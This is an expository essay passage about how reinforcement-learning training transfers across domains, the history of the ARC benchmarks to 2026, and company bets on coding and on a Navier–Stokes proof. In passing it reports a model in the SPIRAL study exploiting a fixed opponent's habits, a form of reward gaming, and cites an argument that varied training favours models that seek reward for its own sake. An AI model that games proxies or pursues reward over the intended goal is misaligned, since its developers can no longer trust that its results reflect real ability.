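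Results were weaker on external benchmarks. After Stojanovski and colleagues trained on generated mathematics tasks, a Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH and a Llama model gained 1.1, while both gained only half a point on GSM8K. These experiments show that transfer can happen, but they don't compare training on a single category with training on a mixture of categories at the same budget.

In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on each of seven puzzles separately, including Sudoku and knights and knaves, and then on a mixture of all seven. Its average score on seven mathematics tests was 44.5% before training, between 44.0% and 46.8% after training on one puzzle, and 48.2% after training on all seven.

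However, the average weights small and large tests equally. The mixture's improvement came from three small tests and amounts to about 18 more correct answers. On the much larger GSM8K and MATH tests, its score changed by less than one point. The paper also doesn't give the starting model or the amount of training, so the mixture may simply have had more training.

Games provide a better-controlled comparison. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by having it play simple text versions of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and a resource negotiation game against itself. The only reward was the result of the game, and the model never trained on a mathematics problem.

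The two sides of a game may have unequal chances of winning, so Liu and colleagues subtracted each side's average score from its result. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and the first player wins 80% of games. The first player's average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so a win counts as 0.4 and a loss as −1.6. The second player's average is −0.6, so a win counts as 1.6. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

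With the correction, the average over eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 43.4% after 400 steps of training on Kuhn poker alone, and to 44.5% after the same number of steps on all three games. Kuhn poker alone therefore produced about nine-tenths of the gain, and the remaining 1.1 points could easily be chance. Training on several games made more difference in play against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Over six games, including three not used in training, the three-game model won 59.5% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the best single-game model.

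The opponent mattered more for reasoning than the number of games. Training against random moves led to collapse. Fixed opponents, such as a smaller Gemini model, helped at first, but progress on the benchmarks then stalled even as the trained model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model was exploiting its opponent's habits, a typical failure when a proxy is optimized too far. The stalled benchmarks show that beating one opponent had stopped being useful practice for reasoning, although the rising win rate could also mean that the model was playing better. In self-play the opponent improves too, so the model kept winning only slightly more than half its games against a recent copy of itself.

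In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained search programs similar to MuZero on four board games and recorded each program's chosen move, an alternative and the likely consequences. Qwen3-4B-Base then generated its own answers while a frozen copy with access to these records guided it word by word. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%. Replacing the search programs with a simple rule-following player still gave 33.9%, so the search programs' stronger play accounts for only a small part of the gain.

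With the number of training steps fixed, a set of 50 environments, made by changing the rules of five games, raised the mathematics average to 39.2%, compared with 36.6% for the ordinary set. This is some of the clearest evidence that variety helps when the number of training steps is equal, although all the training material was board games.

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) studied Absolute Zero, in which one model invents programming tasks and learns to solve them. The tasks grew harder over time, and the trained model did better than the base model when each had few attempts at a test question. With many attempts, the base model caught up, so an endless supply of tasks doesn't by itself produce new abilities.

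### The results together

The next table shows how many points each kind of training added to scores on each kind of test. The numbers are comparable only within a study, because starting models and tests differ between studies. For Yang and colleagues, the last column shows results on the knights and knaves test.

| Trained on | Study | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Logic and puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
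| Mathematics | Li and colleagues | +25.0 | −3.2 | – | +13.4 |
| Mathematics | Yang and colleagues | +25.7 | – | +9.0 | +9.0 |
| Programming | Li and colleagues | −3.3 | +6.5 | – | +13.5 |
| Science | Yang and colleagues | +20.8 | – | +27.3 | +3.6 |
| Two kinds of puzzle | Li and colleagues | +7.0 | +3.9 | – | +52.9 |
| Knights and knaves | Yang and colleagues | +24.2 | – | +13.4 | +76.6 |
| 36 kinds of puzzle | Yang and colleagues | +18.2 | – | +18.5 | +12.8 |
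| Seven kinds of puzzle | Wong and colleagues | +3.7 | – | – | – |
| Kuhn poker | Liu and colleagues | +9.7 | – | +6.4 | – |
| Three games | Liu and colleagues | +10.5 | – | +9.5 | – |
| Mathematics, programming and puzzles | Li and colleagues | +27.3 | +6.2 | – | +40.7 |

The mathematics column makes transfer look easier than it is. Four of the studies reported a starting score for Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500. Liu and colleagues measured 73.4%, Yin and colleagues 71.6% and Molfetta and colleagues 56.4%, while Yang and colleagues recorded about 40% at the first training step. After training on mathematics or games, the model scored between 74% and 80% in the first three studies. Yang and colleagues recorded 66% at the last step of mathematics training, but reported 82.8% for the mathematics-trained model in later comparisons. The starting scores differ much more across studies than the final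 scores do, so a large gain may mostly reflect an unusually low starting measurement.

The science column has a similar problem. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the untrained model scored about 10% on a four-option test, and the model trained on mathematics scored 19.6%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so much of the gain must come from giving answers the marking program could read. Comparisons between two trained models are more reliable, because both have usually learned the format.

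### Spending a fixed budget

A developer who wants good scores in several known domains should probably train on all of them. In subjects such as logic, the first few thousand questions bring gains that training on other subjects doesn't, while mathematics scores improve with almost any training. The earlier finding that training on a single mathematics problem can match training on 1,209 also suggests that extra questions in a familiar subject soon add little. If reinforcement learning mostly reweights strategies a model already has, adding a new subject helps most when its questions require strategies that training on mathematics doesn't reinforce.

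The domains in a training mixture don't need equal shares. Domains that help one another can draw on a common budget, but isolated ones, such as instruction following, need a guaranteed share. Developers can also adjust the shares during training. *Transferability for General Reasoning* describes a method that samples a domain more often when its updates point in a similar direction to those of the other domains. Two small models scored up to 2.8 points higher with this method than with one based only on how much the model was learning from each domain.

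The case for mixing training domains is weaker, but not negligible, for a developer who cares only about mathematics. Compared with a model trained only on mathematics, the mixed-domain model scored about two points lower in one study, about the same or slightly higher in two comparisons, and seven points higher in another. None of these studies gave the mathematics-only model the mixed-domain model's full budget.

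It is less clear which approach better prepares a model for subjects it wasn't trained on. At equal effort, training on varied game rules beat training on ordinary ones by 2.6 points in mathematics, and training on three games beat training on one by 1.1 points. The comparison of 5,000 mathematics questions with 5,000 from many domains, described earlier, had no clear winner. These results lean towards variety, but the differences are small and there were few runs. Variety could also have a drawback that such tests don't measure, since according to one theoretical argument it favours models that seek reward for its own sake.

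### From small models to the largest

These studies used open models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, most of them from the Qwen family. They also used little compute. One SPIRAL run used eight processors for about 25 hours, and even Guru's larger runs used 160 processors for about three days.

Training on games helped much less in models that had already had more training. SPIRAL added 10.5 points to Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.0 to a base model from the Llama family, but only 2.0 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 to a model that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Molfetta and colleagues found almost no change in the mathematics score of Qwen3-8B when it was allowed to reason at length (74.9% before training and 75.0% after), although it still had room to improve. The largest models have had far more training than any of these, so tic-tac-toe or Sudoku is unlikely to add ten points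 to their scores.

Larger models may also gain more from the same reinforcement learning, whether it covers one subject or six. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with Guru-7B at 64 attempts per problem, but the 32-billion-parameter base model did not catch up with Guru-32B within the range tested.

With broader pretraining, more subjects could improve with almost any training, as mathematics does in these studies. That would reduce the need to train on a mixture of domains. But companies now train their largest models for very hard tasks, and in the Guru experiments hard tasks gained least from training on other domains. A frontier developer may therefore need specific training material for each ability it wants, even if easier tests improve without it.

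## The ARC puzzles, a test built to resist targeted training, 2019 to 2026

Developers can train models for almost any test they know about, as they did for MMLU and GSM8K. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, tried to design a test for which such training would be useless. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that AI researchers kept confusing skill with intelligence. Deep Blue had won at chess without the general abilities that people use to play it, and Chollet concluded that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general" and that anyone who wanted a general system would have to optimise for flexibility directly.

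### Intelligence as efficiency

According to Chollet, developers can raise a program's skill at a known task by writing their own knowledge into it or by adding training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one in its memory and repeats the stored action. With unlimited data, the table could master any single video game, but it would have learned nothing useful for other games.

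He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers knew in advance. Leaving out some weights, his measure for systems that reach a given level of skill is the average over many tasks of

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

where generalisation difficulty reflects how far the test situations differ from the practice ones. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, and each starts with 1 unit of prior knowledge. If one needs 1 unit of experience and the other needs 9, the denominators are 2 and 10, so the first system is five times as intelligent by this measure.

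Practice adds to the denominator in Chollet's measure of intelligence, so a high score after heavy practice is weak evidence of intelligence. But outsiders can rarely find out how much a system has practised. Chollet therefore proposed a test with secret tasks that each followed a different rule and were hard to generate in bulk. CoinRun didn't qualify, because developers had the program that makes its levels. He also wanted the tasks to rely only on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes that people seem to be born with.

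### One puzzle in words

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1), had 1,000 puzzles, and he kept 200 of them secret. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and has to draw the "after" grid exactly.

One of Chollet's puzzles has a red shape and a blue shape. In the first example of a simplified version, a red square starts in column 1, with a blue square in column 6 of the same row, and the red square ends up in column 5. In the second example, the red square starts in row 1, with the blue square below it in row 5, and the red square ends up in row 4. The new grid has the red square in column 9 and the blue square in column 2 of the same row.

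After the first example, the rule could be "move red four columns to the right". The second example rules this out, because red moved down three rows. Both examples fit the rule that red moves towards blue until they touch, so in the new grid red should stop in column 3. Finding this rule requires an idea of objects and contact, but no language or factual knowledge. Knowing the rule helps little with the next puzzle, which might involve completing a symmetrical pattern.

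### Three versions and their scores

Two people who tried the secret ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams scored about 20%, using a program that searched combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation, which offered more than $1 million in prizes. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the competition record rose that year from 33% to 55.5%. The main advance was test-time training, in which a model trains further on a puzzle's own examples before answering.

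In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had included many of the public training puzzles in o3's training, so the model had already seen the format. Its scores were still a sharp break from earlier results. The foundation's later paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), notes that models that answer without a long chain of reasoning still do poorly on these puzzles.

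ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. A typical puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the first version. In May 2025, o3 scored 3%. That December, ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%. Specialised systems improved almost as much. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with an offline system that scored 91.25%, up from 24% for the 2025 winner (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

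ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

where the human figure comes from a fairly efficient tester who was new to the game. (A cap limits the credit for beating that tester.) A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels carry more weight.

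At release, the best model scored 0.5%. The foundation normally stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human, so any level it completes earns about 4% or more. The models must therefore have failed most levels rather than completed them slowly.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of about ten testers completed each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

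By late 2026, models scored far higher on the foundation's semi-private games, which it doesn't publish but does send to companies' models for testing.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | – |

(Faisal gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the foundation's December results.)

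### Tailored setups

The two columns differ because of the harness, the software that passes the model each observation and controls what it can remember. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model did so badly. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to about a sixth as much text.

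ARC Prize replied that official scores use one setup, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason to rank companies' models by the standard column. The adapted column is probably better for comparing models with people, since human testers could remember their earlier thinking. Neither of OpenAI's settings contains advice about the games.

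Other harnesses give more help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. The models scored 99% on the public games with no change to their parameters, when the best verified score on the semi-private games was 7.8%. The team also reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better score. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100%.

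Scores on the public games are weak evidence of general ability, because AI developers can study the games. To demonstrate this, the foundation published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one unseen game but stayed at 0% on another unseen game. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such gains don't carry over to unseen games, although in this example the harness helped on one of the two.

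### More computation per task

More computation helped on the first two versions. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that a harness from the company Poetiq, which repeatedly refines a model's answers, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. But cost is a poor guide to accuracy across systems. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

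On ARC-AGI-3, the benefit of more reasoning depended on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the standard score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, while the cost of the whole test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000. With the adapted harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest setting, so more computation was not the main reason for the near-perfect scores. The system was still expensive. Its best run cost about $19,000, or about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

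### Practice on similar puzzles

Chollet had tried to choose puzzles that nobody could generate in bulk, but language models eventually made bulk generation possible. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times. If the practice puzzles cover the range of possible puzzles densely enough, the secret test puzzles will closely resemble some of them, even though the model has never seen the secret ones.

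The foundation believes that something like this happened with both grid versions, whether by accident or on purpose. Its main evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3. The prompt presented the puzzles as numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The model's training data almost certainly included ARC material. This is unsurprising for a popular public dataset, and it doesn't show how much the exposure affected the model's score. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure the effect.

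For the third version, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the 25 public ones. This seems to have worked to some extent, as one prize-winning entrant told ARC Prize (2026) that results on the public games didn't reliably predict the hidden score. But a company can still generate a wide variety of its own games to train on.

The scoring rule wouldn't detect such practice either, because it counts only actions within the game. Chollet's 2019 definition also counts what a system knew and practised beforehand. A model that had trained on a million similar games might learn a new one in very few moves. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, which ARC Prize describes as surpassing human efficiency. The result shows that Astra learns these games in few actions, but not how efficiently it acquired that ability.

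### Very small networks

In 2025 several researchers did well on ARC with networks that could do nothing else. Chollet and colleagues report that the Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million parameters. The model starts with a guess at the output grid and improves it up to 16 times. Its 8% was higher than o3's 3%, though the two scores may be from different sets of puzzles. o3 could also write programs and answer questions about law.

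CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, was smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It starts each puzzle untrained and spends about 20 minutes searching for the shortest description that fits the examples, which is close to the idea behind the Hutter Prize. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small Transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on ARC puzzles alone, and the model scored 44% on the public evaluation puzzles. By December 2026, a network with 76 million parameters had reached 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

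These networks are efficient learners in roughly Chollet's sense, since they learn a rule from very little data. CompressARC's score can't come from practice on other puzzles. But Chollet's definition covers a range of tasks, and these networks solve only coloured-grid puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class instead of general intelligence. Results from the small networks show that this is a real possibility, at least for moderate scores. A high ARC score therefore counts as evidence of general reasoning only if other tests support it.

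### Did the test guide research or wear out?

On a favourable reading, ARC drew effort towards systems that adapt to new problems. According to ARC Prize, at least seven well-funded startups changed their priorities to work on it in 2024. The competitions also rewarded test-time training and small networks that learn from few examples, which tests of knowledge would have done little to encourage. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports Poetiq's claim that its ARC solver is specialised but the broader system behind it is meant for general use, which would be method transfer if true.

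The test probably contributed less to the largest advance on ARC-AGI-1, which came from reasoning models such as o3. These models grew out of earlier work on chain-of-thought prompting, and developers trained them largely on mathematics and programming. ARC showed their new ability more clearly than most other tests did, but there is little evidence that it caused the ability or sped its development.

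The less favourable reading is that developers saturated ARC by targeting it, as they did other benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of the benchmarks they studied were highly saturated. The first version of ARC lasted about five years, the second less than two, and the third about six months on the adapted setup. Lifetimes could also shorten if models were improving faster, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

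Scores fell sharply at each redesign, partly because the foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. The drops therefore do not prove that earlier gains came from practising the old format. How quickly models recover without tailored help is more informative. On the semi-private games and the standard setup, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 7.8% in July, 62.7% in September and 79% in November. Neither harnesses built for the games nor practice on the public ones can easily explain this rise. Over the same period, models also improved greatly on very different work, including the paid freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. General improvement is therefore the most likely main cause, though private training on similar games may have added to it.

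*PotARCin* (2026) uses ARC-AGI-1 to test whether a model that infers a rule from the examples can also apply it in closely related ways. A model that has learned only to produce plausible grids should do worse on these variations.

To show that practice on ARC puzzles itself builds general reasoning, researchers would have to compare models trained with equal compute, with and without ARC-like puzzles. Companies could do this with their leading models, but outsiders can't. The foundation is instead preparing a fourth version of the test for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

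## Company bets on coding and famous mathematical problems, 2025 to 2026

Unlike solutions to ARC puzzles, software is useful outside AI research, and businesses pay a great deal for it. A company that trains models to program can therefore earn money from its training target, and some companies also expect that training to lead to general ability. Reflection wrote in March 2025 that "solving autonomous coding will enable superintelligence more broadly". By superintelligence it means an autonomous system that does most cognitive work on a computer and discovers better ways of doing it, so the claim excludes physical work. Reflection also calls its coding system a practical product and thinks the most important evaluations come from real use. Commercial success would be good evidence that the product works, but not that training on coding leads to broader abilities.

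Misha Laskin, who co-founded the company, explained the thinking behind it in a 2024 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*. He thought language models had breadth but lacked depth, meaning they couldn't reliably finish long tasks. Small errors add up, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At the time, the best coding agents solved fewer than 20% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues. Reflection planned to start with constrained environments such as coding and web browsing, and expand from there.

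Laskin also gave a reason to doubt that deep ability in one subject spreads to others without further training. He said AlphaGo "was only good at one thing" and recalled that the field felt stuck because it could build superhuman agents but not general ones. Language models brought generality, which he attributed to the internet being in effect a huge collection of different tasks. After helping train Google's Gemini for chat, he concluded that the same method would have produced other abilities with other data, because nothing about it was specific to chat. His argument implies that the method carries over to new kinds of work, but that each kind needs its own data. Reflection is therefore betting on starting with a broadly trained model and adding depth in one subject at a time.

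OpenAI wants to lead in coding but describes a broader programme. Its *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and lists software engineering alongside computer use, browsing, cybersecurity, science and professional work.

People who favour coding as a target argue that coding skill carries over to other computer work. They also argue that coding models speed up AI research, which then produces models that are better at everything. This second argument could be right even if a coding model were useless outside programming.

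### From coding to other computer work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) partly tests whether better coding agents can do other jobs. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields including architecture and video production. The score is the share of projects on which judges find the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

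This is a large improvement in 13 months, and roughly what one would expect from Reflection's argument, since coding agents also improved greatly over that time. But developers trained these models on far more than code, including web text, images, mathematics and conversations. OpenAI also reports Astra's progress at operating a computer as a separate achievement, citing tasks such as completing tax forms and working in spreadsheets. If companies work on each ability separately, scores on the Remote Labor Index will rise even if none of these abilities transfers to the others. Epoch AI had the same difficulty interpreting correlated benchmark scores.

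Astra's scores also varied widely by task. On technical tasks that a computer can check, OpenAI reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. But Astra met the professional standard on only about a fifth of the freelance projects. Some of those failures may have come from weak vision or awkward software rather than poor reasoning, so the gap doesn't measure reasoning alone.

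Coding can help with other work more directly, because scripts can do much of what people do on a computer. A model that programs well can convert files, clean up a spreadsheet or build a three-dimensional object from a list of coordinates. These skills would make it more useful to an architect even if it understood buildings no better. They would probably help most with jobs that software can carry out from exact instructions, and least with jobs that depend on the client's taste.

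To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train one copy of a large model further on code alone and another on a mixture, using the same amount of compute, and then test both on freelance projects. Smaller experiments give only a rough idea of the result. The model that Li and colleagues trained on programming alone got better at puzzles but slightly worse at mathematics, so there was some transfer, but it was far from the seamless transfer that Reflection expects.

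### Coding models as AI researchers

Faster programming speeds up research only to the extent that programming was holding it up. If writing code takes 40% of the time in an AI research project and a model makes that part ten times faster, the project takes 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. To get beyond this limit, models have to take over those parts too, which requires more than skill at writing code.

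Google DeepMind's experience fits this calculation. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

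A steady trend is not conclusive, though, because progress might have slowed without AI's help if each improvement is harder to find than the last. As with Epoch AI's scale, equal steps on the index may also require unequal amounts of research. Still, the company had strong commercial reasons to announce a speed-up, and it said it hadn't found a significant one.

A few weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts could both be true if AI's contribution grew during the autumn, or if AI sped up releases without changing the capability trend. But an executive's judgement in an interview is weaker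 evidence than the company's measurements, so the claim that coding models greatly accelerate AI research remained unproven at the end of November 2026.

### A general model on a Millennium Prize problem

Unsolved mathematical problems became another prominent target in 2026. They have advantages over ordinary benchmarks because they have no answer key to leak into the training data and the hardest ones are far harder than any existing test. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Before September 2026, mathematicians had solved only one.

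On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to the problem, which asks whether a smooth flow can break down under the equations that describe how fluids move. The 166-page proof constructs a fluid that starts at rest and, pushed by a smooth outside force, reaches unlimited speed in a finite time while its total energy of motion stays limited. Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026) explains that the official statement of the problem allows such a force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof passed a formal check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step.

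The evidence indicates that the result came from a general model rather than one built for mathematics or fluids. The Deep View quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describing a system the company had been training for "general purpose intelligence". OpenAI also tried the same unreleased model on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. A commercial general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version.

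A "general" model may still have trained heavily on mathematics, however. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that AI companies have used reinforcement learning on thousands of mathematics problems for about two years. The ability behind the result could therefore have come from broad training or from concentrated practice in mathematics.

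OpenAI ran the model in a highly specialised setup, with agents organised into groups that could run code and read stored web pages. The agents first made progress on the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved resources to Navier–Stokes, gave the agents the Euler result and used its coding tool, Codex, to combine promising ideas from different groups. It also brought in newer versions of the model that were still being trained. Staff passed ideas between groups, which the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared to a bumblebee carrying pollen.

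Eventually, about 10,000 agents were working on the problem at once, and they found the proof after 88 hours. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figure of 300 billion output tokens for the whole effort, which would cost about $15 million at Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of those tokens, or roughly $6.5 million. The unreleased model may cost more or less to run. As with the tailored setups for ARC-AGI-3, the achievement belongs to the whole system, and nobody knows how the model would have done with a hundred agents and no human go-betweens.

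OpenAI chose the problem partly because of rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It began work on 1 September after hearing the rumours, and later connected them with work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Knowing that a solution probably exists helps a company decide where to spend its money.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had also been putting their unpublished drafts into Codex, which raises the question, as with contaminated benchmarks, of whether the model had already been exposed to the work. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work and that the proofs differed significantly. It initially added that anonymised data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your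 career?"* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Buckmaster says he has no evidence that OpenAI used the data. Outsiders can check the proof line by line, but they have no comparable way to check what material the model was exposed to.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people find proofs. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recounts that language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights, which removed one of the main motivations for the work. He describes this as having to swallow Sutton's bitter lesson. Companies spent vastly more than his group did, but this is still a clear example of a general approach overtaking one designed for the task.

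Famous problems are limited as a measure of reasoning because each can be used only once. OpenAI's effort used more than half of its tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the announcement contained a solution to only one of the six open Millennium problems. One success among several attempts is weak evidence of how often the model would solve the next problem of similar difficulty.

The problems that models solve may also be unrepresentative of mathematics. In August 2026, Gowers observed that almost all of the most celebrated results from language models had been counterexamples, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. A fluid whose speed becomes infinite is also a counterexample, because it refutes the idea that smooth flows always stay smooth. But Gowers also said that models can find proofs of difficult statements,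 and later results have confirmed this.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI suggested that the same amount of computation could next go towards new materials and cures for diseases. The general model and the technique of coordinating thousands of agents may well be useful there, but the fast checking won't carry over. A computer can verify a proof in hours, while trials of a proposed drug take years, so agents working on drugs would get far less feedback for the same computation.

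Companies may also choose famous problems for reasons that have little to do with general reasoning. In The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, said that the main laboratories are using mathematics "to attract investment". A target that impresses investors can still be good for research, but there is no particular reason to expect the most famous problem to be the most useful one to train or test on.

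### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. He and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed it. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating those problems as benchmarks. They wrote that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

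They argue that a solution to a famous problem has traditionally been a sure sign of new ideas, because nobody could find one without them. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas over many years, until students could learn them from a textbook. A company that rushes to announce solutions may skip the careful writing and the credit to earlier work that this process needs. The declaration warns that if solutions arrive faster than people can absorb them, the supply of true and false statements could grow while the supply of new ideas suffers.

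This is a Goodhart failure much like the one in chess. Solving a problem was a sign of understanding when people did it, because they had to understand the problem to solve it. Tao told The New York Times, whose article The Straits Times reprinted, that the effort of solving a problem is like lifting weights at the gym, and that having a machine lift them for you defeats the purpose.

As an example, Gowers describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11 by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to the constant n! (here 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He didn't prove the theorem, but trying to helped him understand polynomials much better later.

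Even so, Gowers declined to sign. He thinks mathematicians fall along a spectrum, from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those, like him, who mainly want to solve problems and need understanding to do it. He didn't want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. This fairly corrects the claim that mathematics has one primary goal, but the worry remains, since people who enjoy solving problems also lose something if machines solve them first.

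Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two sharper replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb. He expects people to interpret machine proofs together, as they do with human ones, and to decide which are worth understanding. His answer works if enough mathematicians want to do this. The declaration warns that ideas from AI "would never become fully alive" without such people.

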